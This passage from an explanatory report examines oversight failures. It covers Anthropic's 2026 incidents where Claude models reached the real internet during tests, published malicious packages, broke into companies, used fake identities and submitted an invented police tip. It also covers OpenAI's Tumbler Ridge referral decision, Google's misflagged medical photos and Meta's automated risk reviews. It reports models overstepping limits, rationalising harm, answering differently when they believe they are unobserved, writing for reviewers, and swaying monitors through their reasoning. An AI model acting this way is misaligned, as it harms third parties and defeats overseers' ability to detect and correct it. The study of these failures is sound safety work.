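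| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered one firm's database | A simulation | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into a company's system | A sealed copy of the internet | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs, so there were seven runs in all. Each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

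### Two searches

The July review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. To disclose quickly, the company used an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, staff found a set of runs that the search had missed. Those runs also had internet access, and one was the January incident with the early version of Opus 4.6.

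Auditing the agent's judgements by rereading some of the transcripts it cleared would not have helped here, because the agent had never judged these transcripts. Anthropic had also chosen which runs to search based on its belief about which ones could reach the internet, and the incidents happened because that belief was wrong about some environments.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including those from training, from many tests unrelated to security, and from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an automated scan first looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged, about 2% of the total.

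Searching for addresses is crude but hard to fool, since an address on the public internet stays in the record however the model describes it in its reasoning. The scan can't distinguish an attack from an ordinary web search, though, and it could miss a run that reached an outside machine without leaving a recognisable address in the text. Claude can make that distinction, but it may be swayed by the explanations that the model under review wrote as it worked. Anthropic later tested one of its monitors on the same incidents and found that it had this weakness.

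The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as bad or worse. This is limited reassurance, because the people who ran the search already knew about those four, and even a search that catches only 60% of such cases would find all four about 13% of the time. But the task was extremely hard. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, and if Claude had wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had about 9,200 false alarms to check.

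### What the company said in July

On July 30, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. Anthropic argued that the prompts had told the models there was no internet, so they mistook the real systems they found for parts of the exercise. As evidence, it cited the models' chain of thought, in which they regularly described the internet as a simulation.

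Anthropic was somewhat reassured by the internal research model, the most recent of the three, which had stopped without prompting once it recognised a real company. Anthropic suggested that more advanced models might be responding more appropriately, but cautioned that the number of cases was small.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, repeats a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin about a letter in which Anthropic also gave this account to Congress, saying the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Calvin noted that the company later walked back this claim.

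The July post already contained reasons for doubt. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year. A person reading that passage would have seen the mistake at once, but in a summary it could easily have become "the model concluded that the environment was simulated".

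By August 31 Anthropic was also blaming two faults in the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On September 9 it withdrew the July explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

### Reading the same evidence out of context

Most of the September evidence concerns Mythos 5, the case that worried the company most. The company's researchers showed each result the computers had returned during the run, on its own, to a separate copy of Mythos 5 and asked whether it looked like evidence of a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results likely to be real. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real in only three actions, or 1%. It described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72%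 and did not address the question in the other 27%. Excluding that 27%, it still called the evidence real less than 2% of the time.

Part of this gap has an innocent explanation. The model's prompt said there was no internet access, and a model that trusts its prompt should start out sceptical that the internet is real. The copies saw each result without that claim. Suppose the model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the environment is simulated, and each realistic result is four times as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulation. After one result the odds are 99 to 4, and the model is right to keep calling the environment a simulation. After four independent results they are 99 to 256, and it should conclude that the internet is probably real. The Mythos 5 run contained hundreds of results, so the prompt can justify the model's early confidence but hardly its confidence a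 day later.

The researchers also paused the saved run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% as the run went on, and to almost none by the time it published, even though the evidence that the internet was real had been growing.

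Its answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers, but in 27% when it was told that its reply was a private note the operators would not see. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. A reviewer who interrupted the run to ask the model whether everything was all right would probably have been reassured.

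### Changing the evidence

Asking a model what it believes can't show whether the belief caused its actions. To test that, Anthropic used resampling, which means restarting a model many times from a chosen point in a saved transcript, usually after editing what it sees there, and counting how often it takes each action.

Researchers added signs of a real system just as Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. The share of attempts in which the model acknowledged in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. This suggests that it did not act because it thought the internet was simulated. Only a direct statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, and in 22% of the attempts with that statement it looked for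 a simulated way to do the same thing.

When a reminder of the task's limits came immediately before the model's next move, 90% of attempts stopped, compared with 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues mainly because it has been continuing. These runs lasted many hours, so the result is discouraging for any safeguard that consists of clear instructions at the start.

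Resampling also undercut the most hopeful part of the July account, the internal research model's decision to stop after recognising a real company. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original decision may have been luck. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have stopped within a hundred actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were strongly linked, it might have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

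The research model had also drawn the wrong conclusion when it investigated whether the internet was real. It labelled 31% of what it found as evidence of a real system, while a separate copy judged 66% of the same material to be real. But it had little opportunity to give up. When the researchers replayed the run and told the model it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it always stopped within four turns of losing its original target.

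Opus 4.7 needs a different explanation, since its reasoning correctly stated that it had reached a real company. When asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had granted it, it always answered that nobody had. Evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it acted against the company from about 69% to 23%, and a blunt instruction from the user cut it to zero. A reviewer who checked only whether the model had identified its target as real would have found no error in its account.

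The edited transcripts in these experiments can't perfectly reproduce the original test, and in replays that ran over several turns, a Claude model made up the computers' responses. Most replays began partway through, so the model may have been continuing misconduct that was already in its history. Models did much of the grading, and staff could not check every grade. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between two conditions than in any single percentage, because a grader that is too lenient will usually be too lenient in both.

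Tools for inspecting a model's internal activity gave weaker hints. In 44 of the 234 places where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, one tool's description suggested that the model had registered it as real. But that tool can produce false explanations, and the company treats the result as inconclusive. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. They understandably still trust the chain of thought and the model's answers to questions more than the other methods, because they have the most experience interpreting those two, although the chain of thought misled the company in July.

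### The monitor and the reasoning text

Anthropic then asked whether its offline monitor, which reads its staff's agent sessions, would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. On the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of actions, and Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. The model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, and the monitor relied on that description and classified the activity as permitted. When the researchers deleted the reasoning but kept the user's messages, the actions and the results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions.

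A person reading a summary would probably have done no better. If the summarising model had accepted the reasoning, it would have described the session as a long security exercise inside a simulation, and the reviewer would have had no reason to open the transcript.

The research model's run is a strong argument for having monitors read a model's reasoning. The monitor flagged that run, but it would probably have missed it if the model had not noticed the harm it was causing and written it down. Nothing in the user's messages, the actions or the results triggered a flag. Anthropic thinks this may be because those parts of the transcript did not make clear that anybody had been harmed.

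A company could run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and flag a session if either reading raises an alarm. Based on these results, that would have caught both runs, but it would also add false alarms. At the imaginary company with a million sessions a week, if each reading wrongly flagged 1,000 harmless sessions, the two together would produce up to 2,000 false flags, depending on overlap. Anthropic says it is making the monitor harder to sway and has added another monitor with instructions aimed at incidents like these.

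Claude Code's auto mode lets the coding agent work without asking permission at every step, and a classifier checks each action before it happens. That classifier would have denied 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run and 55% in the Opus 4.7 run, but only 7% in the research model's run, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which the classifier's instructions tell it to allow. Anthropic doesn't use this classifier in security tests because it would flag too much of what the tests ask a model to do.

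Training can also teach a model to write for whoever checks its work. In February, Anthropic undid three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to add excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty.

### Correct flags that people dismissed

In these incidents, people trusted a model's account too much. Anthropic's August post describes the opposite error, in which people rejected correct warnings.

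Claude models learn partly by practising on tasks in training environments, where they earn rewards for success. A faulty environment may reward cheating or include a task that nobody can complete honestly. Anthropic uses automated monitors to look for such faults, and a person decides what to do about each flagged environment. By spring 2026 the company was building environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use because of problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat, and reinstated each one only after it was fixed.

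Yet in some cases reviewers had dismissed correct flags as false positives, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. This looks like algorithm aversion, but it could equally be a sensible habit learned from a queue full of false alarms. The company's remedies fit both explanations, since it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and working with the people who build the environments to make the flags more precise. Nobody can say which remedy matters more without knowing how many flags reviewers dismissed and how many of those were correct.

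In an experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, that model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the company's production models did. If a reviewer dismisses a correct flag on such an environment, training on it could therefore change how a model behaves far outside that task. Whether this happened with Mythos 5 is unproven. Anthropic found no single root cause for its behaviour, and mild forms of biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on.

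Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with some environments that taught the model to respect limits, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only for giving up. It trained a second version without these environments. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic chose the second version. The company now regards removing the environments as an error that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. The lower score did reflect a real problem, but it was understandable to treat it as noise at the time.

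### The false police tip

The four incidents all came from security tests, but Anthropic kept reviewing other transcripts. On October 9 it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on cases from ordinary tests and its own staff's work. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms on live websites, including some belonging to American government agencies, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on one of its tools. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

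In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, it submitted a tip from an invented witness who remembered seeing somebody near the scene. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model's instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms.

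Claude sent the tip on July 18, and Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days later. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The department's system had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. This limited the harm, but it probably also meant that nobody in Philadelphia read the tip and complained. The organisations that Anthropic contacted in July had not detected the intrusions either, so a company that relies on outsiders to report what its monitors miss may wait a long time.

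When Anthropic announced that its September search had found no other cases of similar or worse severity, the false tip was nearly eight weeks old and still undiscovered. The announcement was accurate, since the tip was much less serious than a break-in, but it could not rule out conduct that the police would consider grave.

Anthropic's explanation of the tip was more careful than its July account. Based on the transcript, the company thought Claude had been producing example content and had not meant to deceive anybody, but it said this view might change with further analysis. It has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that the company's new blocking tools stopped every reported case in a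 test. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result is weaker evidence that the tools would stop an unfamiliar one.

### What outsiders have been able to check

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident with Mythos 5 in July. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access for a security test. When its first attempts failed, the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but did not succeed.

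AISI and Anthropic published their reviews of this case on October 23. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI found Mythos 5 continued even after it was told that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. It often acknowledged the risk of harm and went ahead. This is worse than Anthropic's September result, in which a flat statement that the target was real stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route. In Anthropic's replays of the new case, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

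The lower figures for other models are encouraging only if those models would behave as well outside a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models do better because of improved training or because they recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's simulations can't settle the matter. In one of them, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, against 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, but the newer models did so only after stating that the scenario was fake. They were right, so the result gives little indication of what they would do on the real internet.

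Anthropic has released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run that published the malicious package, so outsiders can check its interpretation of the most serious incident. For the rest, they depend on METR, which has signed an agreement to investigate the four incidents. The eight-week agreement, which can be extended, gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with it.

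METR published a separate assessment of Anthropic's August Risk Report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. thezvi sums up their verdict as questioning the methodology while agreeing that the risk is low. But like a reviewer reading a session summary, they were judging an account of the evidence by people who had seen more of it.

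Investigators of the incidents are meant to go back to the transcripts. Eight weeks from Anthropic's announcement of the agreement ended in early November, but METR does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026.

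## OpenAI's flagged account before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account, and OpenAI banned it but did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at the town's secondary school, and then herself.

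The monitor flagged the account, and the people who read the conversations took them seriously enough to argue about them. Automation bias therefore explains little here. The rule staff had to apply, and who had the authority to apply it, matter more.

### The decision in June 2025

Sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company's automated system had detected the account and passed it to human reviewers (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether the company should refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the policies but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

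According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), over several days Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it.

Neither O'Leary nor the Journal quoted the messages. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) summarises a later magazine report, based on undisclosed sources, that OpenAI closed the account because the shooter had asked about mass killings at a "famous real-world mall". If that is right, she had named a target, though she later attacked a different place.

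### A rule with three parts

OpenAI's rule in 2025 was to refer a user only if the case involved a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary wrote in her letter that the company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may not discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack with ChatGPT. This suggests that reviewers had previously expected to find all three.

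A rule that requires a target, a weapon and a date misses many dangerous people, however carefully reviewers read. Suppose 60% of future attackers tell the chatbot their target, 70% discuss a weapon and 30% mention a date. If these were independent, about 13% (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3) would meet all three conditions. In practice the share would be higher, because someone who gives a date has probably given the rest as well, but it can't exceed the 30% who mention a date.

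The "imminent" requirement is stricter still. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the flag, so a reviewer in June could hardly have called the attack imminent, and the staff may have applied the rule correctly. The rule is reasonable for interrupting an attack that is about to happen, but much worse for identifying someone who is slowly getting closer to one.

The ban made the second task harder. Van Rootselaar moved to another ChatGPT account, and O'Leary wrote that OpenAI discovered it only after her name became public, although the company has a system for detecting banned users who return. If she typed anything that would have met the test, it was in an account that nobody had connected with the first.

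Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports that in October the FBI arrested a Washington state resident for conspiracy to commit murder. Prosecutors say the resident and the shooter spoke daily on Discord, a messaging platform, during the six months before the shooting, and discussed weapons and possible targets. The accused has pleaded not guilty. Those conversations came after OpenAI's review, so they could not have changed it, but they suggest how much of a plan can take shape where a chatbot company cannot see it.

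A checklist like this can constrain a reviewer as much as a score can. A reviewer who sees only a score may never learn what the person said. With the checklist, she reads every word and may be frightened, but she has to judge only whether the user has stated a plan, and her alarm does not count towards the answer. She can answer correctly, follow the procedure, and still not tell the police about someone she believes is dangerous.

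Companies do have good reasons to use checklists. Without one, reviewers might treat the same conversation differently or be quicker to suspect some groups of users, as people were with Moroccan names in one of the experiments on teachers' jobs. A written rule also gives outsiders something to criticise.

### Who decided

O'Leary did not name anyone who made the decision, and the Journal attributed it to unnamed leaders. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported on 30 complaints filed on September 2 by people who were at the school, in addition to seven from April. The complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, then allegedly overruled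 the investigators.

One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that Lehane or somebody under him made the decision. This legal phrase means that the plaintiffs think the claim is true but do not yet have direct proof.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations considerations play no part. In the remarks Bond quotes, he did not address whether the investigators had recommended a referral or, if they had, who turned it down.

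A later Journal investigation, summarised in Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, describes a wider disagreement over police referrals. At a meeting in the summer of 2025, staff reviewed about ten cases to settle the criteria. Investigators wanted to notify the police far more often than the 15 to 30 times a year that was then usual. The legal team argued for more privacy, reportedly echoing views that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had expressed internally.

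If the investigators did recommend a referral, they had the time and information to judge the case but lacked the authority to refer it. Their review, though careful, would then have been nominal on the question that mattered most. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Altman had apologised to the town.

### Should the threshold be lower?

One argument for a lower threshold is that OpenAI's reviewers had Van Rootselaar's conversations and the police had her history, but nobody had both. Police had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had once removed guns from it, according to The Wall Street Journal. She had also built a video game that simulated a mass shooting. A friend can see a disturbing social media post and report it, but normally only the company can see a conversation with a chatbot.

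Mother Jones (2026) interviewed five specialists in threat assessment, the work of judging whether a person who shows warning signs is likely to become violent. They said that after many mass shootings, investigators find that someone had some of the relevant information and did not pass it on. One American specialist described companies that document their concern but then worry about making a wrongful report until they "talk themselves out of it".

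One argument against referring such accounts to the police is that many of the reports would be wrong. Michael German, a former FBI agent who now works on civil liberties, told the magazine that this kind of monitoring "produces lots of false alarms", and that police often respond badly to the reports they do receive. OpenAI's stated reasons against referral were its users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a young person and their family. It is also unclear whether a referral would have prevented this attack. The police already knew Van Rootselaar and had returned the confiscated guns, though she used different guns in the attack.

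Some of this disagreement arises because the choice is usually between calling the police and only closing an account. Threat assessment teams, which combine mental health and police expertise, can gather more information before anyone visits the user's home. OpenAI now consults such experts, but Mother Jones points out that the company's staff probably know nothing about a user beyond what the user typed.

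A lower threshold would also not help with conversations that OpenAI does not read. More than 9 million people use ChatGPT through business accounts, whose terms largely prevent the company from seeing the content. One specialist said that most of the half-dozen chatbot cases he had seen concerned workplace violence.

### The threshold in numbers

By early 2026 ChatGPT had more than 800 million users. Suppose, for illustration, that each year OpenAI's system flags one user in 100,000 for human review because of violent conversations. That makes about 8,000 accounts. If eight of them belong to people who will go on to attack somebody, the cases that matter are very rare, as in the imaginary company's queue.

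| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers referred, out of 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Other users referred, out of 7,992 | 20 | 800 |
| Total referrals in a year | 22 | 806 |
| Share of referrals that are future attackers | 9% | 0.7% |

The strict rule's total falls within the 15 to 30 referrals a year that the Journal reported for OpenAI in 2025, and the looser rule's total is close to the company's current rate of more than 200 a quarter. Everything else in the table is invented.

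On these numbers, the looser rule finds four more attackers and refers 780 more people who would never have attacked anyone, or 195 for each extra attacker. If the police stopped half of the attackers they heard about, there would be 390 mistaken referrals for each attack prevented. Someone who pictures a mistaken referral as a short, awkward conversation with an officer may accept that, since eight victims died in Tumbler Ridge, but someone who pictures armed police at the door of a troubled teenager who was writing a story may not. The dispute therefore depends largely on how much harm a false referral does and how well the police handle a true one, and OpenAI controls neither. Some of the 800 people will also have needed help, so not all of those referrals are wasted.

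Better data would only partly show whether OpenAI was right to refer a user to the police. According to Mint, OpenAI referred a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting. It did not refer a Texas teenager who acted out shooting his classmates in hours of role-play and uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. Employees know of no violence by the Texan since, but that doesn't show the decision was right, since a dangerous person may never act. If the Tennessee student never attacks anyone, nobody can be sure whether the police prevented an attack.

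### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary said in her letter that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today. That is easy to say once the outcome is known. A better test would mix the account's conversations with similar ones, give them to reviewers who did not know the outcome, and count how many they referred.

She also wrote that the company had brought in outside experts "several months ago" to refine the criteria, so the revision seems to have begun before the shooting. She did not mention any review of accounts banned under the old criteria. If the looser criteria were in effect by the winter, reviewing those bans might have led OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar to the police while she was still planning the shooting.

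O'Leary promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the automated system's thresholds. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes the current procedure. Trained reviewers see the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and relevant patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user. A smaller number of serious cases go to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to rate the risk, so a checklist remains, though it is more flexible than before.

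On October 30 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. That is at least 27 times the earlier yearly rate, if both figures count the same thing. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no breakdown by country or type of threat and did not say how many referrals led to arrests. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including those figures.

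The same announcement included changes that don't require a referral. According to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*, ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such conversations. If it pauses a teenager's account for this reason, the company plans to tell the parents.

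OpenAI linked to a report about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. The company had alerted the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities, and police arrested him on June 19. Daily Pakistan's *Man arrested for Planning Son’s Murder using ChatGPT* says that investigators believed he meant to kill his eight-year-old son by the following day. A court released the farmer with an electronic tag after 54 days in custody because the investigation was running late. Prosecutors had not charged him by then, and his lawyer says the conversations were not serious.

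The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have put a man in jail for eight weeks over idle talk. It was hard for the police to tell which, because OpenAI gave them his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Like a reviewer working from a session summary, they had to judge a conversation from part of it. The arrest came before July, so this referral cannot be one of the 200.

### Canada's response and the court cases

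Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting in February, and David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, called for a national threshold for when AI companies must report threats. In September the province asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that companies and individuals could be held accountable for what an AI system does. Solomon called the published conversations horrifying but would not discuss them during the RCMP's investigation, which is still open.

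The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI about its policies and its dealings with the shooter, opened an investigation in June when the company did not comply, and ordered it in September to hand over documents. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order.

Victims, witnesses and the province are suing OpenAI in California. On September 2 the company asked the court to dismiss the first seven suits, arguing, as Bond reports, that British Columbia was a better place to hear them. The province replied that the main evidence, including the chat logs and the company's internal review records, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*).

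Voters voted out Eby's government in the autumn. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) reports that the departing attorney general, Niki Sharma, urged the incoming Conservative premier to continue the lawsuit and the push for Criminal Code changes.

In the latest ruling, on December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT made public over the objections of OpenAI and Altman, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed only narrow redactions, such as advice on making weapons. Outsiders should be able to see much of what the reviewers saw and judge whether the messages described a target, a means and a time. They would need the internal review records to learn who made the decision and why.

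### The father whose photos Google flagged

A law requiring companies to report threats would have a precedent in the American law that requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a clearing house that passes reports to the police. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page, roughly 300 times the number of violence referrals it would make in six months at its present rate. The law removes much of a company's discretion over whether to report, but people still have to decide what an image shows.

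Google's reviewers got one such decision wrong. In August 2022 Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* reported on a San Francisco father she called Mark. In February 2021 his small son had a painful swelling in the genital area, and a nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation. The parents took them with Mark's phone, which automatically copied them to Google's servers. A doctor diagnosed an infection and prescribed antibiotics. Mark lost access to his Google account two days after they took the pictures.

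Google's classifier looks for abuse images that nobody has catalogued before, and a person checks what it flags before the company makes a report. Here the reviewers confirmed the classifier's mistake. They could see the photographs but not the nurse's request or the diagnosis, because the parents had sent the pictures through the health provider's own system. Google told Hill that its reviewers had noticed no rash or redness. A further search of the account had turned up an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember it, but thought it sounded like a private family moment.

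Mark appealed and explained the infection, but Google refused to restore the account. The San Francisco police, who had opened an investigation, obtained warrants for everything in it, including his messages, searches and location history. Their investigator had trouble reaching Mark because Google had cut off his email and phone number. After reading the material, the investigator concluded that no crime had occurred.

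The investigator had asked what had happened in the family, whereas Google's reviewers had asked whether a picture met a definition. Their question was as narrow as the one OpenAI's staff faced, but it led to the opposite error, penalizing a man who had done nothing wrong. Mark asked Google again and sent the police report, which supplied the missing context and could have led the company to consider more than the picture. Google still kept his account closed.

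## Meta's move to automated product risk reviews

The reviewers at OpenAI and Google saw a case only after a monitor had flagged it. Meta now checks many of its products in a similar way. Before launching or changing a feature, the company runs a product risk review to assess how the feature could harm users and decide what its developers must fix. People used to do almost all of this work, but in spring 2025 Meta began giving much of it to an automated system, which also helps determine which cases people see.

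### What the reviewers did

Allyn and Bond (2025) described the change in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR based on internal documents and interviews with current and former staff. Under the old process, reviewers assessed whether a feature could violate privacy, harm minors or help spread misleading or toxic content. No update could reach the company's billions of users until they approved it.

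Part of this work is a legal duty. In 2018 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating the company, then named Facebook, over the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Users' personal data had gone to outsiders who profiled voters. Michel Protti, Facebook's chief privacy officer for products, announced the outcome in *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020). Facebook accepted a $5 billion fine and new obligations. Protti later oversaw the move to automation.

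The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires a privacy review before Meta introduces any new or modified product, service or practice. The review must assess the risks to users' information, the safeguards against them, and whether users get enough notice. Meta must record whether it approved the product, approved it with conditions or rejected it. If the product poses a "material risk", for example because it targets minors or uses health data, Meta must also write a longer statement that lists any known safeguards it decided not to adopt and explains why.

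The clause doesn't say that a person must conduct the review. It also covers only personal information, so it would not require Meta to ask whether a new ranking algorithm spreads falsehoods.

Human review had problems too. In 2021 the consulting firm Protiviti, the outside assessor required by the order, found the foundations of the privacy program in place but said "substantial additional work" was necessary. In 2023 the FTC's *Order to Show Cause* proposed barring Meta from releasing anything new until an assessor confirmed that the program had no material gaps. Its public version redacts the findings about privacy reviews, so outsiders don't know how much the human reviewers missed and have no baseline for judging the automated system.

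### The questionnaire and the instant decision

An Instagram team might build a feature that suggests group chats to people who live near each other. Under the new process, the team answers a questionnaire about the project. In most cases the system then returns what a Meta slide calls an "instant decision", which identifies risks and sets requirements. For this feature, the requirements might include a consent notice and the deletion of location data after 30 days. The team confirms that it has met the requirements, then launches.

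A human reviewer might have asked whether a violent former partner could use the suggestions to work out which town somebody had moved to. The automated system may miss this risk if no question on the form would reveal it.

According to the documents that NPR obtained, Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. People would still review some projects, including those with new risks and those where the team wanted more feedback, but the product teams would decide which projects people reviewed. Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and kept human expertise for "novel and complex issues". According to the documents, Meta was also considering automated reviews for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content.

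Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, objected to NPR's account. According to *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, he said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said that the system applies rules that people write in advance, such as rules for deleting data. The system sends people any issue that it flags or that the rules don't address. Youth protection and AI governance would be among the first areas to use it.

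Written rules have the advantage that staff can read, debate and correct them. But the system still has to detect when a rule doesn't fit the case. The group chat feature would look well covered because a rule about location data exists, even if whoever wrote it was thinking about advertisers and not former partners.

By March 2026 Meta was describing a larger role for AI. Protti writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that the company conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and that in most cases AI now does "a first pass". It prefills documents, finds the relevant requirements, and scans proposals for problems before testing begins. Experts double-check its work and concentrate on new and high-impact cases, though Protti does not say whether they check every case or a sample. Meta aims to make manual processes "the fallback — not the default".

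Filling in the documents in advance saves time but makes problems easier to miss. An engineer who describes her own feature may remember an awkward detail as she writes, but if she is approving a fluent draft, she has to notice what it left out.

### Meta's case and its critics

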